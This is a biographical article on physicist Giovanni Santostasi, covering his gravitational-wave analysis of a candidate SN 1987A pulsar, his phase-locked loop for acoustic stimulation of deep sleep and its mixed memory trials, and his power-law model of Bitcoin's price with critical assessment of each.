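# Giovanni Santostasi: physicist, sleep researcher and extropy-chat contributor

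## Who is Giovanni Santostasi, and what did he work on as a physicist?

Giovanni Santostasi is a physicist who has published on gravitational waves and sleep. He later became known for a mathematical model of Bitcoin's price. He also posts on extropy-chat, the public mailing list of the extropian movement, a form of transhumanism that began around 1990 and favours using technology to extend human life and abilities. In 2023 he argued there that AI language models such as GPT-4 understand what words mean.

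Giovanni Santostasi received his PhD from Louisiana State University's Department of Physics and Astronomy in 2003. His dissertation was *Gravitational radiation detectability of supernova 1987A's remnant*, and Warren Johnson chaired his committee. By March 2017 he was doing sleep research at Northwestern University. *Acoustic Enhancement of Sleep Slow Oscillations and Concomitant Memory Improvement* (Papalambros, Santostasi and colleagues, 2017) lists him second of seven authors, all with Northwestern addresses. The study used an algorithm to time sounds to the brain waves of deep sleep. The only source for his present role is an undated speaker biography, *Giovanni Santostasi, Ph.D.*, which describes him as the founder of the Scientific Bitcoin Institute and the author of a book, *The Physics of Bitcoin*.

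### A disputed pulsar

Santostasi's main work as a physicist concerned a star, left behind by Supernova 1987A, that may not exist as described. The supernova was the explosion of a star in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy about 168,000 light years away. Detectors on Earth caught a burst of neutrinos from it, which indicated that the core had collapsed into something compact, probably a neutron star, the very dense remnant that some exploding stars leave behind. Astronomers call a neutron star a pulsar when they see its rotation as regular pulses.

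In 2000 John Middleditch and colleagues reported a candidate pulsar in the remnant. They measured rapid changes in the remnant's light at several observatories between 1992 and 1996, and found a signal near 467.5 Hz, or one pulse every 2.14 milliseconds. The signal was also modulated with a period of about 1,000 seconds. Its frequency fell by 2 to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ Hz each second, as expected of a spinning body losing energy. But the signal was intermittent and faded from 1993, and the group did not see it after February 1996. They conceded that there was "no clear evidence of any pulsar of constant intensity and stable timing".

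Santostasi, Johnson and Frank (2003), in *Detectability of Gravitational Waves from SN 1987A*, assumed these numbers were correct and considered what would follow, though they called the case for the pulsar "at best very suggestive". They argued that the pulsar, if real, should be a steady source of gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that accelerating masses produce, at a frequency known in advance. Knowing the frequency makes it much easier to find a faint signal in noisy data.

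### What a wobble has to do with gravitational waves

A star that is perfectly symmetrical about its spin axis emits no gravitational waves, however fast it turns, because the spin doesn't change how its mass is distributed. To emit them, it needs some asymmetry that rotates with it. Middleditch and colleagues had suggested free precession, the wobble of a spinning body whose axis of symmetry is not aligned with its axis of rotation, as in a badly thrown American football. "Free" means that no outside force drives the wobble.

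Suppose the star is slightly flattened or stretched along one axis, and that this axis leans at an angle θ, the wobble angle, from the direction of the star's angular momentum. As the star turns, the leaning axis sweeps out a cone. If φ is how far round the cone it has gone, its three components are sin θ cos φ, sin θ sin φ and cos θ. The gravitational waves depend on products of these components, taken in pairs, since the products describe how the mass is spread:

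- The two horizontal components multiply to ½ sin²θ sin 2φ, which completes two cycles per turn.
- A horizontal component times the vertical one gives, for example, sin θ cos θ cos φ, which completes one.

So the star radiates at its spin frequency and at twice that frequency. *Gravitational radiation sources and signatures*, a 1999 review, gives the same two frequencies and notes that they distinguish a precessing star from a lopsided one that spins without wobbling, which radiates only at twice its spin frequency.

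The wobble angle θ determines how the power is split between the two frequencies. The total radiated power is proportional to sin²θ (16 sin²θ + cos²θ), where the 16 sin²θ term comes from the double frequency. The two shares are equal at about 14 degrees. At 30 degrees the double frequency carries about 84 per cent of the power, which for this pulsar would put most of the signal at 935 Hz.

The wobble also gives the size of the deformation. Physicists express it as the ellipticity, ε, the difference between the star's moments of inertia along and across its symmetry axis, divided by the average. Classical mechanics relates it to the two observed frequencies:

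ε = precession frequency / (spin frequency × cos θ)

For a small wobble angle, cos θ is close to 1, so the ellipticity is roughly the spin period divided by the modulation period. Dividing 2.14 milliseconds by 1,000 seconds gives about 2 in a million, which on a star ten kilometres in radius is a bulge on the order of centimetres. The observed modulation period wandered between about 935 and 1,430 seconds, giving an ellipticity between 2.3 and 1.5 in a million. A larger wobble angle would raise the ellipticity, doubling it at 60 degrees.

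To pin down the angle, Santostasi and colleagues needed a second equation, and they took it from the spin-down. If gravitational waves carry off all the energy the star loses, general relativity gives

spin-down rate = (2G/5c⁵) ε² I₀ ω⁵ sin²θ (16 sin²θ + cos²θ)

where ω is the spin rate in radians per second and I₀ is the moment of inertia of whatever part of the star takes part in the wobble. In the first equation ε rises with the wobble angle; in the second, for a fixed spin-down, it falls. The two curves cross at one point, and that point gives both unknowns.

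The answer still depends on I₀, which nobody knew. It could cover the whole star or, if the fluid inside does not wobble with the crust, only the solid crust, about a hundredth of the total. The less of the star that wobbles, the larger the angle must be to account for the same energy loss.

One observation supported the assumption about energy loss. Middleditch and colleagues had plotted the spin-down rate against the square of the precession frequency and found points consistent with a straight line through the origin. Substituting the first equation into the second gives that relation if θ is constant. Ordinary magnetic braking, which slows most pulsars, would have added a constant and moved the line above the origin.

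### The prediction

The strength of a gravitational wave is its strain, the fraction by which it stretches and squeezes distances. Santostasi and colleagues estimated a typical strain of 5 × 10⁻²⁷ at the Earth, far below the noise of any detector. A steady signal of known frequency can still be detected, because noise averages out over time while the signal adds up. The observation time needed grows as the square of the ratio of the detector's noise to the target strain, and they required a signal four times as strong as the remaining noise.

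This comes to about two million years with the detectors then running, whose noise they put at around 10⁻²⁰. The first-generation LIGO, the American pair of laser detectors, was expected to reach 10⁻²² when fully optimised, which by the same formula would still have required about 200 years. Its planned successor, LIGO II, had a projected noise of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁴, which reduced the time to about 17 days. Across the plausible values of I₀, the time ranged from days to months. The estimate assumed that the operators could retune LIGO II to move its lowest noise level from 350 Hz up to the pulsar's frequency.

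They also checked whether a computer could do the search. The pulsar's frequency would have drifted by the time LIGO II was running, so analysts would need to try about 120 million combinations of frequency and spin-down for ten days of data. Without filtering, this would have taken months on a computer performing a trillion operations a second. By first filtering the data to the narrow band where they expected the signal, they cut the load to under a billion operations a second, which computers of the time could easily handle.

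### The trouble with the model

The paper contains a serious objection to its own model. A wobbling star's centrifugal bulge keeps shifting through the crust and straining it, by roughly 0.046 × sin θ for a star of standard size, where θ is the wobble angle. Experiments with crystals suggested that a crust would break at a strain of about 0.01, which limits the angle to 13 degrees. Every solution that Santostasi and colleagues found was above 30 degrees, where the strain is more than twice the limit. They fairly concluded that either the crust is stronger than crystals in a laboratory, or the model is too simple, or the reading of the observations is wrong. If any version of the model survived, it would be one near the smallest angle, with most of the star taking part, which is also the version with the shortest detection time.

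They quote an earlier estimate that friction inside the star damps free precession within 400 to 10,000 wobbles, but give it little weight. For a 1,000-second wobble, that is between five days and four months. The reported signal spanned four years, so something would have had to keep restarting the wobble. *Gravitational waves from freely precessing neutron stars*, from the same period, treats this decay as a key feature of its model, and finds that the handful of other pulsars suspected of precessing spin too slowly to interest gravitational-wave astronomers.

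The open disagreement was with D. I. Jones and Nils Andersson, who had published a study of precessing neutron stars in 2001. In *Gravitational waves from rotating neutron stars*, Jones (2001) concluded from that study that such stars do not look like a promising source of gravitational waves, and contrasted this view with the Middleditch report. The dispute was about the wobble angle. The modulation period had changed by a factor of about 1.5, so if precession caused the modulation, the star's deformation must have changed too. Yet the straight line in the Middleditch data requires a constant wobble angle. Jones and Andersson found it hard to see how the deformation could change so much without changing the wobble angle.

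Santostasi and colleagues replied using Euler's equations, the standard description of a rotating body, extended to let the moments of inertia vary. They argued that because the deformation is only a few millionths of the whole, the rotation axis barely moves within the body even if the size of the deformation changes severalfold. They also calculated the angle from each published data point and found that it varied by no more than a couple of degrees.

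The reply is weaker than it seems because its equations let the bulge grow or shrink but keep its axis fixed in the star. The star is so nearly round that the bulge alone determines where the symmetry axis lies, so a crustal fracture that moved part of the bulge sideways could shift the axis and change the wobble angle. The check against the data is not independent either, because it uses the same two equations, which give a constant angle for any data on a straight line through the origin, whatever the star is actually doing.

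### What became of the pulsar

Nobody has confirmed the 2.14-millisecond pulsar. Two decades after the paper, *Improved Upper Limits on Gravitational Wave Emission from NS 1987A* (Owen, Lindblom and colleagues, 2023) still described the remnant as one from which astronomers see no pulses.

The evidence for some kind of neutron star, however, has become strong. In *Emission lines due to ionizing radiation from a compact object* (2024), Fransson and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope to find narrow infrared lines of argon and sulphur from gas close to the centre of the debris, where something is stripping electrons from the atoms. The line strengths fit radiation from a hot, cooling neutron star or from a pulsar wind nebula, the cloud of fast particles that a pulsar blows around itself. A second round of Webb observations, reported in *The compact object and innermost ejecta of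 SN 1987A* (2025), ruled out neither explanation but included one iron line that neither accounts for. The source is off-centre and its lines are shifted towards the blue, which could mean that the explosion kicked the star away at about 510 kilometres a second. *The evolution of the mid-infrared spectrum of SN 1987A* (April 2026) still considers the same two explanations. None of these observations gives a rotation period, so they neither support nor rule out a spin of 467.5 Hz.

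LIGO II became Advanced LIGO, which began observing in September 2015, later than the 2003 paper's estimate of four or five years. Sun, Melatos and colleagues (2016) had only first-generation data for *Cross-correlation search for continuous gravitational waves from a compact object*. Owen, Lindblom and Pinheiro (2022) used the new detectors in *First Constraining Upper Limits on Gravitational Wave Emission from NS 1987A*, and again in a wider search a year later. In the most recent search, *Directional Search for Persistent Gravitational Waves*, Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025) from the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations combined data up to January 2024 and, like the earlier searches, found no signal.

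| Search | Band | Best limit on strain | Includes 467.5 Hz? | Includes 935 Hz? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 2016 | 75–450 Hz | 3.8 × 10⁻²⁵ | No | No |
| Owen and colleagues, 2022 | 75–275 Hz | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | No | No |
| Owen and colleagues, 2023 | 35–1,050 Hz | below 2.3 × 10⁻²⁵ from 50 to 600 Hz | Yes | Yes |
| Abac and colleagues, 2025 | 20 to about 1,700 Hz | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁵ | Yes | Yes |

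None of the searches was sensitive enough to detect the signal predicted in 2003, so these results do not refute the prediction. The best limit in the table is about twenty times higher than a strain of 5 × 10⁻²⁷. At its highest frequencies, the 2023 search could detect ellipticities down to about 16 in a million, but the ellipticity in question is 2 in a million.

Owen and colleagues were also looking for a different sort of star. They assumed that gravitational waves had been slowing its spin rapidly since its birth. At 935 Hz, the signal's frequency would then fall at least 250 times faster than Middleditch's figures imply. The 2025 search suits a slow drift much better, though the signal would still have crossed several of the narrow frequency bins that the analysis treats separately. But that search compares the detectors' data in stretches of 192 seconds, whereas the 2003 estimate got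 its sensitivity from following a wave's phase for weeks. Abac and colleagues take the Webb results as having established that the neutron star exists, and add that its parameters remain unknown.

### A filter for a bar detector

The other half of Santostasi's dissertation dealt with ALLEGRO, an instrument at his own university. It was a resonant bar, a heavy metal cylinder that a passing gravitational wave would make ring faintly. The bar had two resonant modes, and the group's existing software, built to catch short bursts, tracked each one separately and added their energies only at the end. Santostasi built a filter that worked on the frequencies in the data and treated both modes as one system. He tested both filters on simulated and real data, and his was more efficient, most clearly when both modes were involved.

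## What did he build for sleep research at Northwestern, and what did the trials find?

At Northwestern, Santostasi developed an algorithm that tracks the large brain waves of deep sleep and plays short sounds in time with them. As in his earlier work, this meant following a rhythm in noisy data. The sounds strengthen the waves for a few seconds, but it is much less certain that they improve memory.

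### Slow oscillations and memory

Researchers record sleep with EEG (electroencephalography), which measures the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In deep sleep, the EEG shows large waves called slow oscillations, about one a second. They appear because neurons across the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fall silent together (the down state) and then become active together (the up state).

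New memories depend at first on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and later on the cortex. *Acoustic stimulation and other emerging approaches to enhance sleep* (2026), a review from Johns Hopkins University, describes this transfer as happening during the up state, when cortical neurons are most excitable. The hippocampus replays recent experience during this state, and sleep spindles, short bursts of faster activity, help link it to the cortex. Deep sleep declines with age, so strengthening its slow waves might help older people remember.

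A brief sound can strengthen slow waves, but only at the right moment. In 2013 Ngo and colleagues reported that sounds timed to the up state increased slow waves in young adults and improved their recall of word pairs, while sounds timed to the down state did neither. *Protocol for modulating anesthesia delta oscillations using closed loop auditory stimulation*, from March 2026, gives the current view that a sound on the rising part of the wave reinforces it, while one on the falling part tends to disrupt it. This is probably because neurons are already becoming active on the rising part, and the sound adds to that activity. In *Random auditory stimulation during sleep disturbs traveling slow waves and declarative memory*, from June 2026, sounds played without regard to the wave's timing reduced deep sleep and impaired memory.

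The sounds have to be timed precisely. At 0.8 Hz one cycle lasts 1.25 seconds, so a sound that is 100 milliseconds late misses its target by 29 degrees of phase (the wave's position in its cycle). Santostasi's equipment took about 70 milliseconds to turn a reading into a sound, a delay of 20 degrees. The program can easily allow for a constant delay, but it also has to predict the wave's phase, which is harder because slow waves come in short bursts and vary in frequency between about 0.5 and 4 Hz.

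### How the phase-locked loop works

Santostasi, Malkani and colleagues (2016), in *Phase-locked loop for precisely timed acoustic stimulation during sleep*, borrowed their solution from radio engineering. A phase-locked loop is a feedback method that keeps an internal oscillator in step with an incoming wave. The standard way to measure phase, the Hilbert transform, needs data from after the moment in question as well as before it, so it cannot guide a sound in real time. The loop needs only the past. It works like this:

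1. An electrode on the forehead picks up the EEG, which reaches the computer in packets every 20 milliseconds. The program waits for deep sleep, which it recognises by at least six slow waves within 30 seconds.
2. The program multiplies the EEG by the output of its own oscillator, a wave generated in software and offset by a quarter of a cycle. If the EEG is sin(ωt + φ₁) and the oscillator is cos(ωt + φ₂), where ω is their shared frequency and φ₁ and φ₂ are their phases, the product is ½ sin(φ₁ − φ₂) + ½ sin(2ωt + φ₁ + φ₂).
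3. A filter removes the second term, which oscillates at twice the frequency of the wave. The remaining term depends only on the phase difference. It is positive when the oscillator lags behind the EEG, negative when it runs ahead and zero when the two are in step.
4. The program multiplies this error by a fixed gain and adds it to the oscillator's frequency. A lagging oscillator therefore speeds up until it has caught up, and one that is ahead slows down.
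5. When the oscillator reaches the target phase, just before the peak of the up state, the program plays a sound lasting 50 milliseconds. It aims slightly early to cover the delay in the equipment.

The loop takes about 3.7 seconds, or roughly three waves, to lock on. A faster loop would lock on sooner but would also follow every irregularity in the EEG. Between bursts of slow waves, the oscillator drifts to about 1.1 Hz and the sounds continue, to try to provoke a new wave. The program plays five sounds, stays silent for five cycles, then repeats. It pauses for 30 seconds if the EEG shows signs that the sleeper is stirring.

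### How accurate was it?

The new method had to improve on two simpler ones. In 2010 Giulio Tononi, later a co-author of the 2016 paper, and colleagues played one tone a second regardless of brain activity. If the sleeper's waves run at 0.8 Hz, each tone arrives 72 degrees earlier in the cycle than the one before, so five tones cover the whole wave, including the parts where a sound doesn't help. Ngo and colleagues instead waited for the EEG voltage to drop below a threshold, which marks a down state, and played the sound after a fixed delay. This keeps the sound close to the up state, but the delay suits only a wave of typical length, and a weak wave may never reach the threshold.

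Santostasi and colleagues tested the loop on five people aged 21 to 25. Each took one afternoon nap with sounds and one sham nap with silent headphones. The target phase was 240 degrees, with the up state peaking at 270. The tones averaged 240.4 degrees, with a standard deviation of 25.6 degrees, or about 90 milliseconds at 0.8 Hz. For tones that coincided with large slow waves, they reported an average of 243.2 degrees and a standard deviation of 3.1.

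They then simulated Ngo's method on the same recordings, working from its published description, and got an average of 220.7 degrees with a standard deviation of 52.3. Their loop looks more accurate, but the paper exaggerates the difference by comparing Ngo's result for all the data with the loop's result for large waves only. Across all the data, the standard deviations are 52 degrees for Ngo's method and 26 for the loop. The figure of 3.1 degrees is also hard to reconcile with the paper's report that the error in the loop's phase estimate during slow waves had a standard deviation of 9.9 degrees. Later trials did not come close to 3 degrees.

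In the naps, slow-wave activity (EEG power between 0.5 and 4 Hz) was 15 per cent higher during the sounds than at matching times in the sham nap. It was 53 per cent higher than in the silent blocks of the same nap, partly because it dropped below the sham level once the sounds stopped. The same drop occurred in the later trials.

### The trial in older adults

The 2017 trial by Papalambros and colleagues tested the method on older adults, the group it was meant to help. Thirteen healthy people aged 60 to 84, ten of them women, spent two nights in the laboratory at least a week apart. On one night they heard bursts of pink noise, which has more power at low frequencies than white noise does. On the sham night the program also tracked their brain waves but played nothing. The order was random, and the participants did not know which night was which. Each evening they learned 88 word pairs,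 such as "energy" and "oil", and took a recall test before bed and another in the morning.

Slow-wave activity was 8 per cent higher during the blocks of sound than in the matching blocks of the sham night, but it did not change over the whole night. The researchers described this as a reorganisation of slow-wave activity, with more during the sounds and less in between. Time in the deepest stage of sleep was about 12 minutes shorter on the night with sound, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

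Recall improved overnight by 9.2 words with sound and 3.1 without, a significant difference (p = 0.02), and eleven of the thirteen people did better with sound. That is a large effect for one night, but part of it arose because participants happened to recall about two words fewer on the evening before the sound night than before the sham night, which left more room to improve. The morning scores, 52.1 with sound and 47.8 without, did not differ significantly.

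Two correlations fit the theory. People whose slow waves responded more to the sounds gained more words (r = 0.64), as did people whose sounds arrived closer to the peak of the up state (r = 0.63). With thirteen people, either correlation could be due to chance. The timing also varied more than in the young nappers, with a standard deviation of 73 degrees across all sounds (a quarter of a second at 0.8 Hz) and 33 degrees for the larger waves.

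The sample limits how widely the result applies, because the participants averaged 17.5 years of education and the researchers excluded four other people, for reasons that included too little deep sleep. Nobody tested the participants' hearing objectively, and a single night cannot show whether the benefit lasts or builds up. The paper does not report that the staff who ran the memory tests did not know which condition each participant was in.

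### People with mild cognitive impairment

The group next tried the method on people whose memory was already failing. Papalambros, Weintraub and colleagues (2019), in *Acoustic enhancement of sleep slow oscillations in mild cognitive impairment*, recruited nine people aged 62 to 86 with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory that still allows independent living but often precedes Alzheimer's disease. Participants again had one night of sound and one sham night, but this time with 44 word pairs.

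The algorithm could still follow their weaker waves. Slow-wave activity rose by 11 per cent during the sounds and fell by about 7 per cent in the silences, again with no gain over the night. Memory did not clearly improve. Participants gained 1.4 words overnight with sound and 0.1 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.56 in the paper's text and 0.39 in a figure caption). Five people did better with sound, two did the same and two did worse. Five of the nine had recalled fewer than ten words before going to sleep, so they had few to retain overnight.

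The researchers put more weight on another correlation, between how much people's slow waves responded and how many words they gained (r = 0.78). One person with a large response and a large gain strongly influenced that figure. Even if the correlation holds, it may only mean that healthier brains respond better to sound. The strong responders also scored higher on a general test of thinking that morning, but the group's average on that test was the same after both nights.

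Northwestern University acknowledged in *Pink noise boosts deep sleep mild cognitive impairment patients* (2019) that the memory gain was not significant, but also quoted Roneil Malkani, the study's senior author, as saying that "improving sleep is a promising novel approach to stave off dementia". The study lasted one night and included nine people, so it cannot show whether improving sleep prevents dementia.

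### Who did what

Santostasi's largest contribution was the algorithm. He was first and corresponding author of the 2016 paper, and both trials used his loop. He also helped design the 2017 trial, collect and analyse its data, and write the paper. His part in the 2019 trial was smaller. Its contribution statement appears to list him, with his initials reversed, among those who designed the study, but not among those who gathered the data or wrote the paper. By then he was working for a company, DeepWave Technologies.

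Nelly Papalambros was first author of both trials and did much of the data collection and analysis. Malkani, a neurologist, worked on all three papers and scored the sleep recordings in both trials without knowing which night was which. Phyllis Zee, of the neurology department, was last author in 2016 and 2017, usually the senior researcher's position. She and Ken Paller, of the psychology department, helped design both trials. Santostasi, Zee and Paller disclosed in 2017 that they had filed a provisional patent on the technique. Northwestern owns the patent granted in 2020, *Phase-locked loop to enhance slow wave sleep*, which lists Santostasi and Zee as the inventors.

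### A replication that failed

The best evidence against the memory claim came from New York University later in 2019. Henin, Borges and colleagues ran two experiments with young adults, reported in *Closed-Loop Acoustic Stimulation Enhances Sleep Oscillations But Not Memory Performance* (2019). Twelve people took naps, and the sounds strengthened their slow waves and spindles but did not improve their recall of word pairs or their ability to navigate a virtual city.

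The researchers then repeated Ngo's overnight experiment with 19 people, up from 11 in the original. They used the same word pairs, translated from German, and deliberately changed one part of the procedure so that neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which night had sound. Again, the oscillations grew stronger but memory did not improve. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about four times as likely if the sounds made no difference to recall as if they did.

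| Trial | Participants | Timing | Word pairs | Overnight gain with sound | Overnight gain with sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and colleagues, 2013 | 11 young adults | Fixed delay | 120 | 22.2 | 13.0 |
| Papalambros and colleagues, 2017 | 13 older adults | Phase-locked loop | 88 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| Papalambros and colleagues, 2019 | 9 people with mild cognitive impairment | Phase-locked loop | 44 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
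| Henin and colleagues, 2019 | 19 young adults | Fixed delay | 120 | 23.9 | 25.0 |

Ngo's participants and Henin's gained about the same number of words with sound, but Ngo's did much worse than Henin's in the sham condition. That could be due to chance, a difference between the two groups of people, or experimenters knowing which nights had sound.

Henin's result does not directly contradict the Northwestern trial, which used older participants and a different way of timing the sounds. The timing may have affected the result. Henin's participants had slower waves than Ngo's, averaging 0.87 Hz, but the second sound of each pair still came a fixed 1.075 seconds after the first. For an average wave that is about 23 degrees too early, the kind of error a phase-locked loop should correct. Still, the sounds did strengthen the oscillations, and the case for the method depends on stronger oscillations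 improving memory.

The earlier positive results had also been shrinking. Henin and colleagues listed effect sizes, which express the difference between sound and sham relative to the spread of scores. The effect size was 1.07 in Ngo's study and 0.65 in a later overnight study by another group. The smallest of the three, 0.41, came from *Effects of phase-locked acoustic stimulation during a nap on EEG spectra* (Ong, Lo and colleagues, 2015), a study of 16 young adults in Singapore. It used the Northwestern loop, and Santostasi, Paller and Zee were co-authors. Three other studies had found no benefit to memory.

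### Where the method stands now

Researchers now broadly agree that well-timed sound strengthens slow waves. *The Future of Non‐Invasive Brain Stimulation in Sleep Medicine*, a 2025 review, calls the technique highly reliable for this purpose. But the effect is brief and self-limiting, and the Johns Hopkins reviewers conclude that the technique adds little, if anything, to total deep sleep.

The evidence on memory is still mixed. The Johns Hopkins review lists several further failures to improve word recall, one of them in adults aged 49 to 63. A 2025 experiment that combined sound with electrical stimulation also found no gain, according to Sheybani (2026) in *Combining Stimulation Protocols to Probe Memory Consolidation*. *Acoustic stimulation during slow wave sleep shows delayed effects on memory performance*, a 2024 study of three consecutive nights of sound, reports a more hopeful result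 for older people, though the benefit appeared only after a delay. If that result holds up, one-night trials like Northwestern's may have tested memory too soon.

No one has shown that the precision of Santostasi's phase-locked loop brings a benefit over simpler timing. In *Real-Time Excitation of Slow Oscillations during Deep Sleep Using Acoustic Stimulation*, Piorecky, Koudelka and colleagues (2021) replayed recorded EEG through their own versions of a phase-locked loop and a simple fixed delay, and found the fixed delay more reliable. The Johns Hopkins reviewers found no trial that compared the two directly in sleeping people. They think a fixed delay is good enough in many settings, especially for young adults, but that tighter timing may matter more for older people and others with weak slow waves, the groups Northwestern studied.

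One newer alternative is the headband described in *Closed-Loop Acoustic Stimulation of Slow Oscillations Using a Wireless EEG Headband* (October 2026). It fits a sine wave to the last 1.6 seconds of EEG and plays a sound only when the fit is good.

Phase-locked loops nevertheless remain in use, including in devices for the home. Horlacher, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *Home-based deep sleep modulation in Parkinson's disease*, gave ten patients a portable device that uses a phase-locked loop to time its sounds. Each patient used it for two weeks with sound and two weeks without, and neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. The device recorded 271 of the 280 nights, and the boost to slow waves did not fade over the two weeks. The patients reported feeling less sleepy in the morning after the weeks with sound, but in daytime nap tests they fell asleep just as quickly as before.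 The researchers had selected patients who responded to the sounds at screening, so the trial cannot show how well the method would work for patients in general.

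## What did he do after Northwestern?

Santostasi tried to turn the sleep algorithm into a product for the home. He then moved on to Bitcoin, which he now studies full time.

His company, DeepWave Technologies, dates from 2016 and has at most ten employees, according to femtech.health's *DeepWave Technologies Company*. It planned an EEG headband based on the technique Northwestern had patented. An undated article in Sleep Review names Santostasi as founder and chief scientific officer, and reports that the investor Deep Knowledge Life Sciences was leading the first funding round. The article also repeats a claim that the algorithm raised older adults' memory scores by an average of 400 per cent, though the 2017 trial found a much smaller benefit.

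The US National Institutes of Health gave the company $222,900 for work between September 2020 and May 2023, with Santostasi as principal investigator. The grant summary, NIH's *Healthy Aging*, describes a plan to build the headband, try it on people aged 60 and over, and test whether seven consecutive nights of sound improve memory more than one night. No results from the seven-night test seem to have appeared, and there is no sign that the headband went on sale.

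### From a Reddit post to an institute

Santostasi described his Bitcoin work in a March 2026 interview, Stephan Livera Podcast's *The Physics of Bitcoin* (2026). He said that in 2012 he noticed a power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, between Bitcoin's price and its number of addresses, the identifiers people use to receive bitcoins. In 2018 he found another between the price and time, and posted it on Reddit. Another podcast, Crypto Voices' *Episode 172*, gives 2013 as the year he first saw the pattern. The idea reached a wide audience only in early 2024. In January 2026, *Rethinking Bitcoin Valuation*, by the consultants Rosa and Balavadze (2026), covered it alongside models based on liquidity and energy.

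He told the podcast that he should have written scientific papers from the start, but was busy with neuroscience and AI and wanted to share his enthusiasm with other Bitcoin supporters. He founded and directs the Scientific Bitcoin Institute, which is partly an attempt to catch up on publishing. It is a research nonprofit, according to BTC Prague's conference biography, *Giovanni Santostasi*. CryptoSlate's undated profile, *Giovanni Santostasi*, also lists him as chief executive of a company called Quantonomy. His main paper on the power law, written with Stephen Perrenod, appeared in the journal *Nonlinear Science* in 2026.

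His book, *The Physics of Bitcoin* (2026), is for newcomers and sceptics. It introduces network theory and power laws, and in one chapter he tries to define Bitcoin's value in nearly mathematical terms. The book is advocacy as well as science, since he hopes it will win converts to Bitcoin.

### The formula

The model is a single equation:

price = A × tⁿ

Here t is the time since the first block in Bitcoin's public ledger, on 3 January 2009. A sets the level of the price and n sets how steeply it rises. Taking logarithms gives log price = log A + n log t, which is a straight line of slope n on a chart with two logarithmic axes. Exponential growth is a straight line when only the price axis is logarithmic, but Bitcoin's price history bends on that kind of chart. Santostasi thinks people in finance missed the pattern because they rarely take the logarithm of time.

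He and Perrenod fitted the equation to daily prices from 2010 to 2026 and got n = 5.69 and an R² of 0.961 (Baquero and Menezes, 2026, *Deceleration without identification*). The line therefore accounts for about 96 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the price, but the price can still be far from the trend. In a nearly identical fit, Baquero and Menezes (2026, *Bitcoin's Power Law*) found a residual spread of 0.30 in the base-10 logarithm, which is a factor of two either way. If the trend is at $100,000, a price of $50,000 or $200,000 is unremarkable.

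With n = 5.7, doubling Bitcoin's age multiplies the trend price by 2⁵·⁷, or about 52. But each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the yearly growth rate keeps falling. The trend price rises by 72 per cent between ages 10 and 11, and by 32 per cent between ages 20 and 21.

### Why he expects a power law

Santostasi attributes Bitcoin's growth to feedback. In his account, new users push up the price, which makes mining more profitable. Miners, who earn new bitcoins by running the computers that record transactions, then add computing power. That makes the network harder to attack, which attracts more users. On the website of his online course, Giovanni Santostasi's School, he writes that power laws emerge whenever a process feeds its output back in as input.

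That is not always true. Savings that earn compound interest also feed their output back in, but they grow exponentially. For a power law, the feedback has to weaken as the system grows. With n = 5.7, the amount added each year must be proportional to the system's size raised to the power 0.82, whereas exponential growth requires a power of exactly 1. So the theory has to explain why the feedback weakens by this much.

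The paper with Perrenod is more specific, treating n as the product of two exponents, because addresses grow as a power of time and price grows as a power of the number of addresses. The second relationship generalises Metcalfe's law, the idea that a network's value grows as the square of its membership because the number of possible pairs does. If price follows the square, as Santostasi assumed in the interview, addresses must grow roughly as t²·⁸⁵. To explain this growth, he pointed to research which found that the members and links of WeChat, Weibo and other social networks grow as power laws, and said that he had got the same result for Bitcoin with the same method.

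He also compares Bitcoin to cities and living things. A colony of bacteria that doubles every five minutes may take a year to fill half a lake, but it fills the other half in five minutes and then starves. An elephant's tusk grows more slowly as it gets bigger, and he thinks Bitcoin's slowing growth likewise gives it time to adapt. According to notes to an earlier interview on the Stephan Livera Podcast, he sees power-law growth in cities but not in corporations. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the best-known power laws for animals and cities compare many animals or cities of different sizes, such as how much food a mouse and an elephant need, while Bitcoin is one network followed over time.

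### The forecasts

Santostasi forecast a bitcoin peak near $210,000 in January 2026, which did not happen. One bitcoin cost $91,288 on 2 December 2025, according to Hostetler (2026) in *Current price of Bitcoin for December 2, 2026*, and about $71,000 at the time of the March interview. On 2 December 2026 it cost $59,818. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin's Four-Year Cycle*, put that price at 53 per cent below the record, which implies a record of about $127,000, far below Santostasi's forecast.

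This miss is stronger evidence against his account of Bitcoin's booms and busts than against the long-term trend. Perly Charts' *Long-term power law chart*, which uses his formula, showed the trend at $141,000 on 26 October 2026. Working back with n = 5.7 gives about $108,000 for January, so he was assuming a bubble that would take the price to nearly twice the trend. In *Bitcoin's Not-so-Hidden Structure*, his co-author Perrenod gives a different theory of these swings, rejecting the popular four-year cycle and arguing that the pattern repeats each time Bitcoin's age roughly doubles.

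Santostasi made two longer forecasts in March 2026, and repeated them that May according to Digital Money Box's *Here's When Bitcoin Could Reach $10 Million Under Power Law Model*:

- $1 million in about eight years, or around 2034
- $10 million in about 20 years, or around 2046

Both simply extend the trend line. Starting from Perly's figure, it reaches $1 million in early 2034 and $10 million in mid-2046.

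He doesn't expect Bitcoin to run out of users before then. If the price follows the square of the number of users, a hundredfold rise requires only ten times as many people. He was rounding the price up to $100,000 when it was $71,000. He estimates that Bitcoin has 100 to 200 million users now. At $10 million each, all bitcoins together would be worth about $210 trillion. He expects the power law to break down a few years later, as that total approaches the wealth of the world.

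### Does a close fit show that there is a law?

In the interview Santostasi said "there is no doubt that Bitcoin is a power law", and that random data doesn't behave this way. But random data can, because two series that both drift steadily upwards will often fit each other closely even if nothing connects them, and both time and Bitcoin's price have this upward trend, though the price has sometimes fallen.

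Baquero and Menezes showed this with 1,000 simulated price histories. Each one grew at a constant average rate, with random steps as volatile as Bitcoin's, and followed no power law. They then fitted a power law to every history. The median R² was 0.90, the exponents centred on 6.1, and the power law fitted 14 per cent of the histories better than it fitted Bitcoin's.

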